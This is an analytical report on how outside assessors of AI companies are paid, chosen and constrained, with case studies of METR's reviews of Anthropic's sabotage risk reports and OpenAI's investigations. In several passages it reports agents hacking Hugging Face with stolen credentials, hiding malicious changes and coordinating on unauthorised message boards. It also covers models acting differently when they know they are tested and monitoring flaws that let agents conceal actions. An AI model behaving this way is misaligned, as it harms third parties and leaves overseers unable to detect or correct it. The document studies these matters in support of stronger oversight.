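The flat fee covered the cost of the work and left a small profit. For the re-checks, technical staff from the colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent college staff to some of the plants in the ordinary system, without warning auditors that this could happen, so that they could compare auditors' figures with independent ones under both systems.

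### What changed

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants kept suspended particles in their chimney gases within the legal limit, and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit. The auditors seem to have invented numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

Across all the pollutants, auditors reported readings within the limit 29 percentage points more often than the re-checks did. The new terms narrowed that gap by 23 points, or about 80%, but some false reporting continued. For suspended particles, 39% of auditors' readings under the new terms still fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the re-checks.

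Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at the plants with the new terms than at the others, so the improvement did not come only from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. This may be the study's most useful result for anyone hiring an assessor, because a firm with a good record may still write a poor report if the terms are wrong.

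Plants on the new terms also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The difference depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system. Capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were real.

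The proportion of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities less than 10% of the time when its own inspectors found a reading slightly over the limit, but more than 70% of the time when the reading was more than ten times the limit. A moderately dirty plant therefore had little to fear from an honest audit. An AI company would likewise have less reason to act on an assessor's findings if nobody penalised it for ignoring them.

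### What the experiment leaves mixed together

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, and there were too few plants to test each separately. So the experiment can't show that paying auditors centrally matters more than checking their work. A company that moved its assessor's fee into a neutral fund and changed nothing else could not expect an 80% improvement.

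Duflo and colleagues offer weaker evidence about the effects of the individual changes. The reward for accuracy was introduced a year after the others, and the pollution that auditors reported under the new terms then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary system. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the reward is the obvious explanation. There are also tentative signs that audit firms became more accurate at plants in the ordinary system after a re-check there, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

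The researchers think the parts of the reform depend on each other. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the figures. If the plant still chooses the auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and re-checks alone give only weak protection. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the samples.

The study lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect might fade if the people re-checking the audits began to collude with the auditors. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

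### Pollution readings and hazard judgements

The experiment is hard to copy for hazard analysis because no instrument can measure "all the important hazards of this company". In a pollution audit, a second team can roughly check the first team's reading by measuring the particles from the same chimney with the same instrument. Honest teams of hazard analysts can produce different lists, so a disagreement between them doesn't show that either was lenient. An analyst can also be lenient without inventing anything, by leaving out an awkward scenario or by calling a risk tolerable, as the ministry's team did with the Nimrod's fire hazard.

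This makes leniency harder to catch, so there is more reason to worry about an assessor's incentives in hazard analysis than in pollution audits. It also weakens the remedy, because an accuracy bonus needs something to measure accuracy against. Paying assessors for each hazard they find would reward longer lists rather than more accurate ones.

Still, parts of a hazard analysis are matters of fact. A second assessor could check whether the security staff can actually shut an agent down, or whether the release committee sees the full test results. A funder could also plant a known fault, such as a safeguard with no owner, in the documents given to the assessor. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Rahman on a similar test, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the person paid to watch reports it. Planting a fault would catch an assessor that had not read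 the documents, though it would not show whether the assessor can find subtle dangers.

The Gujarat auditors were also unusually dishonest, and there is no evidence that assessors of AI companies fabricate results. These assessors are more likely to soften a phrase or leave out a question, and the experiment did not measure how far better terms of appointment and payment would reduce that.

### Enron and the rating agencies

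Two American failures suggest that the problem extends beyond small audit firms in Gujarat. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions from it in consulting fees. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than risk losing a valuable client, according to Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Enron's collapse in the early 2000s destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions. The consulting fees gave Andersen a reason beyond the audit fee to keep Enron happy, though we can't know whether it would have acted differently without them.

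Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid credit rating agencies to grade the bundles. The policy researcher Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency's analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top grade, the bank would go to a more compliant competitor. The evidence here is better than for Enron. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings two agencies gave the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

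The reforms that followed mostly let companies keep choosing their own assessors. After Enron, Congress put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight body but did not require companies to rotate auditors, which three former heads of the financial regulator had supported. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge for their ratings upfront. An agency then has its money before the client sees the grade, which removes one reason to inflate it, but the client can still go elsewhere next time. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which anyone other than the audited party hired the auditor.

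### Who pays the assessors of AI companies

AI companies usually decide which assessors to let in, much as the plants in Gujarat did. What differs is who pays.

METR relies on donations. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), it announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and that it cannot take donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

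METR does accept free use of the companies' models, and it needs their permission to study unreleased ones. It has disclosed that both "incentivize a cordial relationship" with the companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, though it stood by its conclusions. Refusing the fee removed one source of pressure, but a company that disliked a report could still decline to take part in the next one.

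Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI models, takes the opposite view of fees. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and says Apollo generally asks its clients for the market rate. Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the result, and any separate grant or investment from an organisation it evaluates or expects to evaluate. The first rule prevents the crudest bargain available to a plant in Gujarat, which could make an auditor's payment depend on the report, but it can't remove the hope of another contract.

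Anthropic pays Accenture, a consultancy, directly to embed staff from Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Accenture also has a separate arrangement to promote businesses' use of Anthropic's AI tools, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. The resemblance to Andersen is uncomfortable, although it isn't public how much the other business is worth to Accenture. Anthropic seems to regard paying Accenture directly as temporary. CNBC quotes it as writing that "Long-term, we think funding should come from pooled or government sources."

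Some evaluators are also for-profit companies with outside investors. Vals AI, which tests how well models do tasks from particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. An evaluator with many customers is hurt less by losing one. But its investors will expect it to grow, and if a few AI companies supply most of the work, it may have trouble growing without them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an assessor might ask "Is my business going to dry up?" after an unflattering report.

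Money also limits what assessors can do, as the low prices did in Gujarat. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator said that testing a model responsibly on serious, unpublished software flaws would require buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. An AI company had dismissed the concern and suggested the model could look for flaws on the open internet. Outside evaluators also often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR. An assessor without enough money or time may honestly report the results of a weaker test, and the public may not notice the difference.

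### Shares and job offers

An assessor's staff can have financial interests that do not appear in its accounts. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some of the people skilled enough to assess frontier AI will come from the AI companies, and that they usually can't sell their shares in a former employer for some time. Those shares give them a reason to go easy on the company, even if the assessor itself takes no fee.

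To limit conflicts of interest, Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. The rule is sensible but, as Apollo describes it, would not exclude someone with shares in a rival, who could gain from a harsh report. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at the last two. Former employees know where to look, which is very useful in a hazard analysis, and they do not necessarily still own shares in the companies they left.

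People also move into AI companies, and an assessor who hopes to work for one has a reason not to annoy it. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, June 2026) describes economists and philosophers leaving universities for AI companies, where an entry-level research economist at Anthropic could earn nearly three times a typical professor's salary. These were outside experts and commentators rather than assessors, but the companies want assessors' skills at least as much. Hashim compares the movement to the revolving door between regulators and industry, where people's incentives may shift too subtly for anyone to notice.

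A contract could bar the assessor's staff from joining the company for a year or two afterwards. This would probably work better for a hazard analyst from aviation, who can find work elsewhere, than for a young AI researcher whose likely employers are mostly AI companies. The Gujarat experiment did not test restrictions on auditors' later jobs or shareholdings.

### Whether reputation and donors are enough

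There is a reasonable case that assessors don't need new rules about money. A company that hires an outsider in order to be believed gains little from one that nobody believes, so assessors have a strong interest in protecting their reputations. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They also accept that where a few large auditors dominate a market, each has more to lose from a bad report. Scholl notes that Andersen's clients abandoned it after Enron. Donors could add some discipline too, because people who give to METR to support independent evidence could stop if they thought the evidence was slanted.

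The rating agencies are a difficult case for this argument. Scholl argues that the penalties for their bad ratings came years late and never threatened their survival, while refusing to give good grades would have lost them business immediately. Reputation disciplines assessors best when mistakes come to light quickly, but an assessor could overlook a route to a rare catastrophe for years and keep an excellent reputation, and donors are no better placed to notice the mistake.

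Donors can also have conflicts of interest. In September 2026 Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, alleged that METR is supported by two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which are funded partly by Anthropic shares belonging to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Protos repeated the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* but said it had not checked it. METR names neither organisation among the donors on its website, but the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds, so readers can't trace all the money. Moskovitz said that the shares were entirely in a foundation and brought him no personal benefit. A foundation still has more to give away if its shares rise, and Protos calculated from *Forbes* estimates that the holding could be worth more than $7 billion.

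Even if the allegation were true, the pressure would be weaker than in Gujarat, where a plant could drop its auditor over a single report. A donor with shares would have to put pressure on an organisation that has many other supporters. Dependence on one donor would be more worrying, and large gifts make it more likely. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch, a research group that runs AI benchmarks, $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Donors may also care what a report concludes, and someone who gives because they fear AI may prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one.

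### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. Koivula and Tlaie compare these contributions to the audit fees of large American companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and philanthropists could add to it. Assessors would have to move on from a company after a set period, and they would have a protected way to report interference.

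The fund would take the choice of assessor away from the company being assessed, and its income would not depend on donors' enthusiasm. These advantages would matter more than the amount of money, because METR's recent fundraising exceeds the largest of those contributions.

The plan resembles the first half of the Gujarat package in that a central fund chooses and pays the assessor, though it does not choose at random. It has no equivalent of the unannounced re-checks or the reward for accuracy. Koivula and Tlaie mention the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person has to check the work. The fund could build on this by paying a second assessor to repeat part of an analysis without seeing the first one's results. If the companies controlled the fund's board, they would still jointly choose their own assessors.

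Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI companies than for textile plants. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms that did much the same work, whereas few organisations can assess a frontier AI company, and they have different skills. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work, as it does in financial auditing and would in hazard analysis. Scholl objects that random assignment removes the competition that is supposed to push assessors to improve their methods. That is a real drawback, although competition for clients can also reward speed and leniency, as Scholl's account of the rating agencies shows.

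Until such a fund exists, a company could adopt parts of the Gujarat terms on its own. It could pay the whole fee in advance, set it high enough to cover the work, and let someone other than its managers choose the assessor. Anthropic already limits its managers' choice a little, since its Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve the reviewers of its Risk Reports.

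## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews assessing the arguments in risk reports that Anthropic had written about its own models. The reports were not hazard analyses, but a company could write its own hazard analysis and have it reviewed in much the same way.

Anthropic's first report, a trial, was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025). It argued that the models Anthropic had released posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) the same day. The next spring, METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).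 METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) then covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, about whether the same model could automate scientific research.

| | Pilot report | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Automated research section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time METR took | 10 weeks | 3 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Confidential material | Full report, internal critique, sample test data, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Full report, internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal critique, survey questions, some monitoring results |
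| Anthropic's control over publication | Checked for confidential information; changed nothing | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one point | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| METR's view of the conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, but only because of outside evidence |

For the two sabotage reports, METR commented on the redactions as well as the argument, and found the redactions mostly reasonable. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, so it presumably did the work without a fee.

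In 2025 METR tried to check whether Anthropic was telling it the truth. It gave the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and that employee's account broadly matched the company's. METR's two reviews from the following spring describe no interviews. A company that wanted to mislead its reviewer could probably have done so under these terms.

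### Agreement with the conclusion, doubts about the argument

METR objected mostly to the reports' reasoning. In 2025 METR thought Anthropic was too confident that it would notice bad intentions in a model's written reasoning and that the model had not recognised its tests as tests. A model that knows it is being watched may behave better than usual, which makes good results weaker evidence. By 2026 METR considered this the main weakness of the Opus 4.6 report. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

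Opus 4.6 found most of Anthropic's tests of how well it could work alone too easy, so the company asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. METR's most useful finding, from its review of the sabotage report, was that five of the 16 had at first called this likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after Anthropic contacted them.

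For its next review, METR obtained the survey questions and more detail about the follow-up. It learned that one of the five people had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted that person as a no. METR's previous review had repeated the mistake because METR had only Anthropic's account to work from.

A more serious flaw in the questions was that the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%, so the survey couldn't show that the chance was very low. METR also thought the survey's title and wording might have biased people towards reassuring answers.

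In this May review, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but still agreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because its own tests suggested this and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. In March, METR (2026) had also written that it would have been less confident about sabotage if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

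The absence of incidents is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but nobody can have that evidence before a release. If a model were dangerous, its deployment would reveal this only through an incident. A reviewer deciding before release would have only its own tests and the company's evidence, and METR said that on the company's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic about automated research.

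### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic revised its reports in response. In one case, it had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to write reasoning that looks harmless. Nothing in the draft gave a reader reason to doubt Anthropic's statement, but when METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It rewrote parts of the pilot report and suggested steps to avoid the problem in future models.

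METR's list of objections to the pilot report also shrank, from six significant and 17 minor ones to three significant and nine minor, although some of the final objections were new. After Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report, METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. For the automated research section, METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey count and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption.

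In 2026 METR published its reviews of the original drafts alongside the updated ones, and recommended the originals to readers. This was an improvement on 2025, when it published only the final review. A reader who sees only the objections left in the final review can't tell how good the company's first draft was, which is better evidence of how the company analyses risk when nobody is checking.

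METR withdrew or softened several objections because of explanations Anthropic gave in private correspondence, which the public cannot examine. In one exchange, Anthropic said that an experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated what Opus 4.6 could do. METR became slightly less worried about the result, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

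Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 sabotage report on 10 February, and METR began its official review the next day, according to Anthropic's policy log. The review could improve the report but came too late to affect the decision to release the model. By the time METR finished reviewing the automated research section, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

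### Dangers that are not on the list

The pilot report divided sabotage into nine pathways, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or tampering with safety research. Anthropic argued that if the risk from each was low, the risk of sabotage was low overall. That follows only if the nine pathways cover nearly all the important ways sabotage could happen. METR agreed with Anthropic's inference.

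The Opus 4.6 report listed eight pathways, leaving out the one in which a model leaks information to sabotage its developer. METR again agreed that low risk on every pathway meant low risk overall, and did not comment on the change. Anthropic may have had a good reason for it, such as covering leaks under another heading. But METR gave both lists the same approval, which suggests that it did not examine very closely whether either was complete.

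METR did catch some omissions. It noted in 2025 that a model could do harm by steering safety researchers in the wrong direction, as well as by spoiling their experiments. In 2026 it pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it. It also noticed that the Opus 4.6 report no longer listed one of the conditions its conclusion depended on, namely that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale. METR knew to look for that condition because the pilot report had included it.

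These omissions were all closely related to something Anthropic had written, either in the report under review or in the previous one. A reviewer works through an argument claim by claim, so if nobody thought of a pathway, there is no claim about it for the reviewer to dispute. Anthropic reinforces this habit in its policy by asking reviewers whether a report contains enough information to assess "the identified risks".

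Dividing a report among several reviewers makes this worse. Since July, Anthropic's policy has explicitly allowed it, provided that at least one reviewer sees each section. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, while METR has reviewed misalignment and automated research. Each can do a good job without asking whether a chapter is missing. In a post about the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic had left cyberattacks out of its core threats, though he understood the argument that they were not catastrophic enough on their own. No reviewer of an existing chapter is responsible for judging whether cyberattacks should be included.

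A structured method would probably help reviewers notice dangers they had not thought of. If Anthropic gave them an STPA analysis with its report, they could look for blank entries. The two STPA studies of AI companies both raised the question of who can order a model's shutdown, which METR's two sabotage reviews do not discuss, although they cover monitoring at length. METR came fairly close to asking for such an analysis in 2026, when it recommended that Anthropic study broadly how it uses AI systems internally and what opportunities those systems have for sabotage.

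Anthropic would still draw the diagram itself, and METR could no more see a channel the company forgot to draw than a pathway it forgot to list. Reviewers could address this with little effort by writing their own list of dangers before reading the company's, then comparing the two as separate teams of analysts would. METR could not have done this properly in 2025, because a few of its staff had already commented informally on early drafts.

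### Anthropic's rules for reviewers

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, added a section on outside review. In the current text, Anthropic calls outside review an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

Conflict-of-interest rules bar the reviewing organisation, the individuals who do the review and their managers from having a financial interest in Anthropic. Those individuals and managers also may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at the company. Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights.

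Only the review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report would have met the policy's 30-day deadline. Anthropic doesn't have to send a report to the outside reviewers until after its executives have approved it. Anthropic hopes to have the outside review finished before its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust consider the report, but doesn't yet require this.

The policy also promises that reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. In spring 2026, however, Anthropic's actual terms allowed it to veto METR's reviews altogether. It never did, and METR said it wanted to remove the veto in future. But an assessor who knows that the client can block a review has a reason to write something the client will accept, and readers cannot tell how that affects the wording. For its own Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March, METR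 already had agreements that gave the participating companies no right to approve the text.

Most of the outside review so far seems to have been voluntary. Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not used its power to request a review of the August report. METR reviewed two sections of it anyway, and its *Updates* page dates those reviews to 20 October and 5 November. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended that every frontier developer have at least one independent evaluator publish a review of its risk reports. This goes beyond Anthropic's own policy, which requires outside review only in certain cases.

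Even a compulsory review would start from what the company chose to write. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomed the Risk Reports for their transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised METR more access than it had been given before. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their offices. On 9 September the company said it would give "wide-ranging access" to METR, which had investigated security incidents at OpenAI. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported the promise on the same day as the news that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's Sam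 Altman matched the pledge three days later.

The terms took another five weeks to agree. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes disputes in which Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access.

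Anthropic announced the arrangement the next day. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what they cover. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR has since listed on its website an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October.

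This removes several weaknesses of the earlier reviews. METR no longer needs a call for volunteers to find someone to interview, and it can look for dangers that Anthropic never wrote down. Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Not seeing the architecture may matter, because METR's checklist in 2025 included an assumption about how much computation a model does between one visible word and the next. That amount depends partly on the architecture, so METR might still have to rely on what Anthropic tells it.

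Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure. Krell's firm sells security services, but his point about staffing is hard to dispute. Six people cannot read everything that a large company produces, so they have to choose what to read, and a control structure would give them a better basis for choosing than what Anthropic's staff happen to mention. The arrangement also differs from bank supervision in that Anthropic chose METR, while banks can't choose their examiners.

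Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic is setting up two lower tiers, and evaluators in the bottom one, including SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Some control over what SecureBio publishes is reasonable, since details about biological weapons could help an attacker, but for now Anthropic can also block criticism of its work on one of the most serious risks it has identified. The company said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review.

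## OpenAI's outside investigators and assessors in 2026

OpenAI brought outside researchers into its offices in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked the start-up Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. In November it signed agreements with four organisations for further work inside the company. The outsiders investigated one incident or tested models and safeguards, and did not carry out a hazard analysis. But a company that commissioned one would have to settle the same questions about what outsiders may see, whom they may talk to and what they may publish.

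### Six days on site

METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, to investigate the attack. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, joined them under contract to METR. They agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started work there that evening. They planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back for two more on 5 August and another two on 15 August. METR published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

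The agreement listed seven questions for the investigators to answer: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. OpenAI added the last question. It also set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records the team read dated from 7 July or later.

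These limits meant the investigators could not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had been going on since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well it had investigated the incident or whether its planned remedies would help. They could therefore describe what the agents did, but not explain why nobody at OpenAI had stopped them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company did not know at the time that the attack was happening.

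OpenAI kept the questions about safeguards for its own investigation. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, it said it had brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check key findings and help identify changes to its technology, policies and procedures. METR did not check the report's claims or see it before publication. The public therefore has an independent account of how the agents behaved, but must rely on OpenAI's account of how its safeguards failed.

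### Checking that the records were complete

For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the team about 285 transcripts, which record everything an agent did and its written reasoning. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. The search might have missed agents that had done something less obvious, and the investigators had no good way to tell whether it had.

They wrote these limitations into their drafts, and OpenAI responded by inviting them back and sharing more data. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI had used a simple search for any agent that had interacted with the main message board. The team picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this sample, METR estimated that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant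 activity on the board.

A hazard analyst could use the same technique. If a company says its release committee reviews every model, the analyst could pick several past releases at random from the public record and ask for the minutes of each decision. Those minutes would be much stronger evidence than minutes the company chose.

The team still depended on OpenAI for its data, because it could request records but had no direct access to the systems that held them. It also could not query the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to that model too. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to the team in some depth, and METR found them forthcoming.

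The investigators could not follow every lead in six days. They discovered one of the agents' more ambitious experiments late in their work and never found out how it ended. They also added an anecdote after leaving the building, when they could no longer check the transcript to see whether the agent had carried out its plan.

### Giving the reading to AI agents

Many of the transcripts were millions of words long, or nearly so, and three people could have read only a fraction of them. They had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR considered the agents much less reliable than human researchers. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

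The agents also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an attacker used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The agent that summarised this episode did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The team had a second agent review the case, and that agent suggested that the first had perhaps made the behaviour sound too worrying.

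GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation, since it accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no instance of the model lying in its analysis but was not confident it would have noticed. Using another company's model would have avoided this conflict of interest, although OpenAI might well have refused to let a competitor's model process its confidential transcripts.

Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. METR still thought the investigation would have been completely infeasible without the agents in the time available. It also thought a human with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of their mistakes.

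This is a useful test of the idea that language models could supply much of the labour for a hazard analysis. The models let the investigators search a huge record quickly, but the investigators had trouble checking the results because both the transcripts and the agents' reports were hard to follow. STPA might make checking a little easier, since each entry is short and links to the one before it. A reviewer would still need to go back to the evidence behind the most important entries.

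### OpenAI's influence on the published account

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's account, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The two sides agreed on wording to mark most of the cuts, and METR stated at the start that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotes in the public version, so METR paraphrased others.

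Even with these cuts, the public version was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own, according to Fortune. The restrictions affected the choice of questions more than the amount of detail.

OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidentiality, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. METR's staff stood by their conclusions, but METR disclosed that they also knew a harsh account might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

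Some readers thought OpenAI had got too much credit. A comment on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* posted to the forum LessWrong accused the company of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then claiming an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral body to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. That is a fair standard for finding out why an accident happened, but OpenAI had commissioned something narrower, and METR was open about the limits.

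### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood were also testing the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. Each sent one researcher for an exercise from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could study internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

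The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Another might have let Codex agents bypass security restrictions and act with all of the user's permissions. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

This exercise came closer to hazard analysis than the incident investigation did, because the researchers looked for ways a safeguard could fail in future. But it covered only one safeguard. A hazard analyst would also ask who receives the monitor's alerts, how quickly they act and whether they have the authority to stop an agent.

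OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. A company has good reason to keep an unfixed security flaw secret. It is harder to see why the evaluators could not even mention that they had left something out, since that would barely help an attacker. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in later work.

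### The four agreements of November 2026

Sam Altman pledged in September 2026 that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that evaluators with this kind of access continuously assess how a company monitors its internal agents, the security controls on those agents and the alignment of its models. It also recommended detailed public reports at least every quarter.

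OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work also supports its commitment to independent assessment under a White House accord.

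| Assessor | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models at several stages of training, training data, test results, monitoring records and some researchers | Two reports |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | Models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
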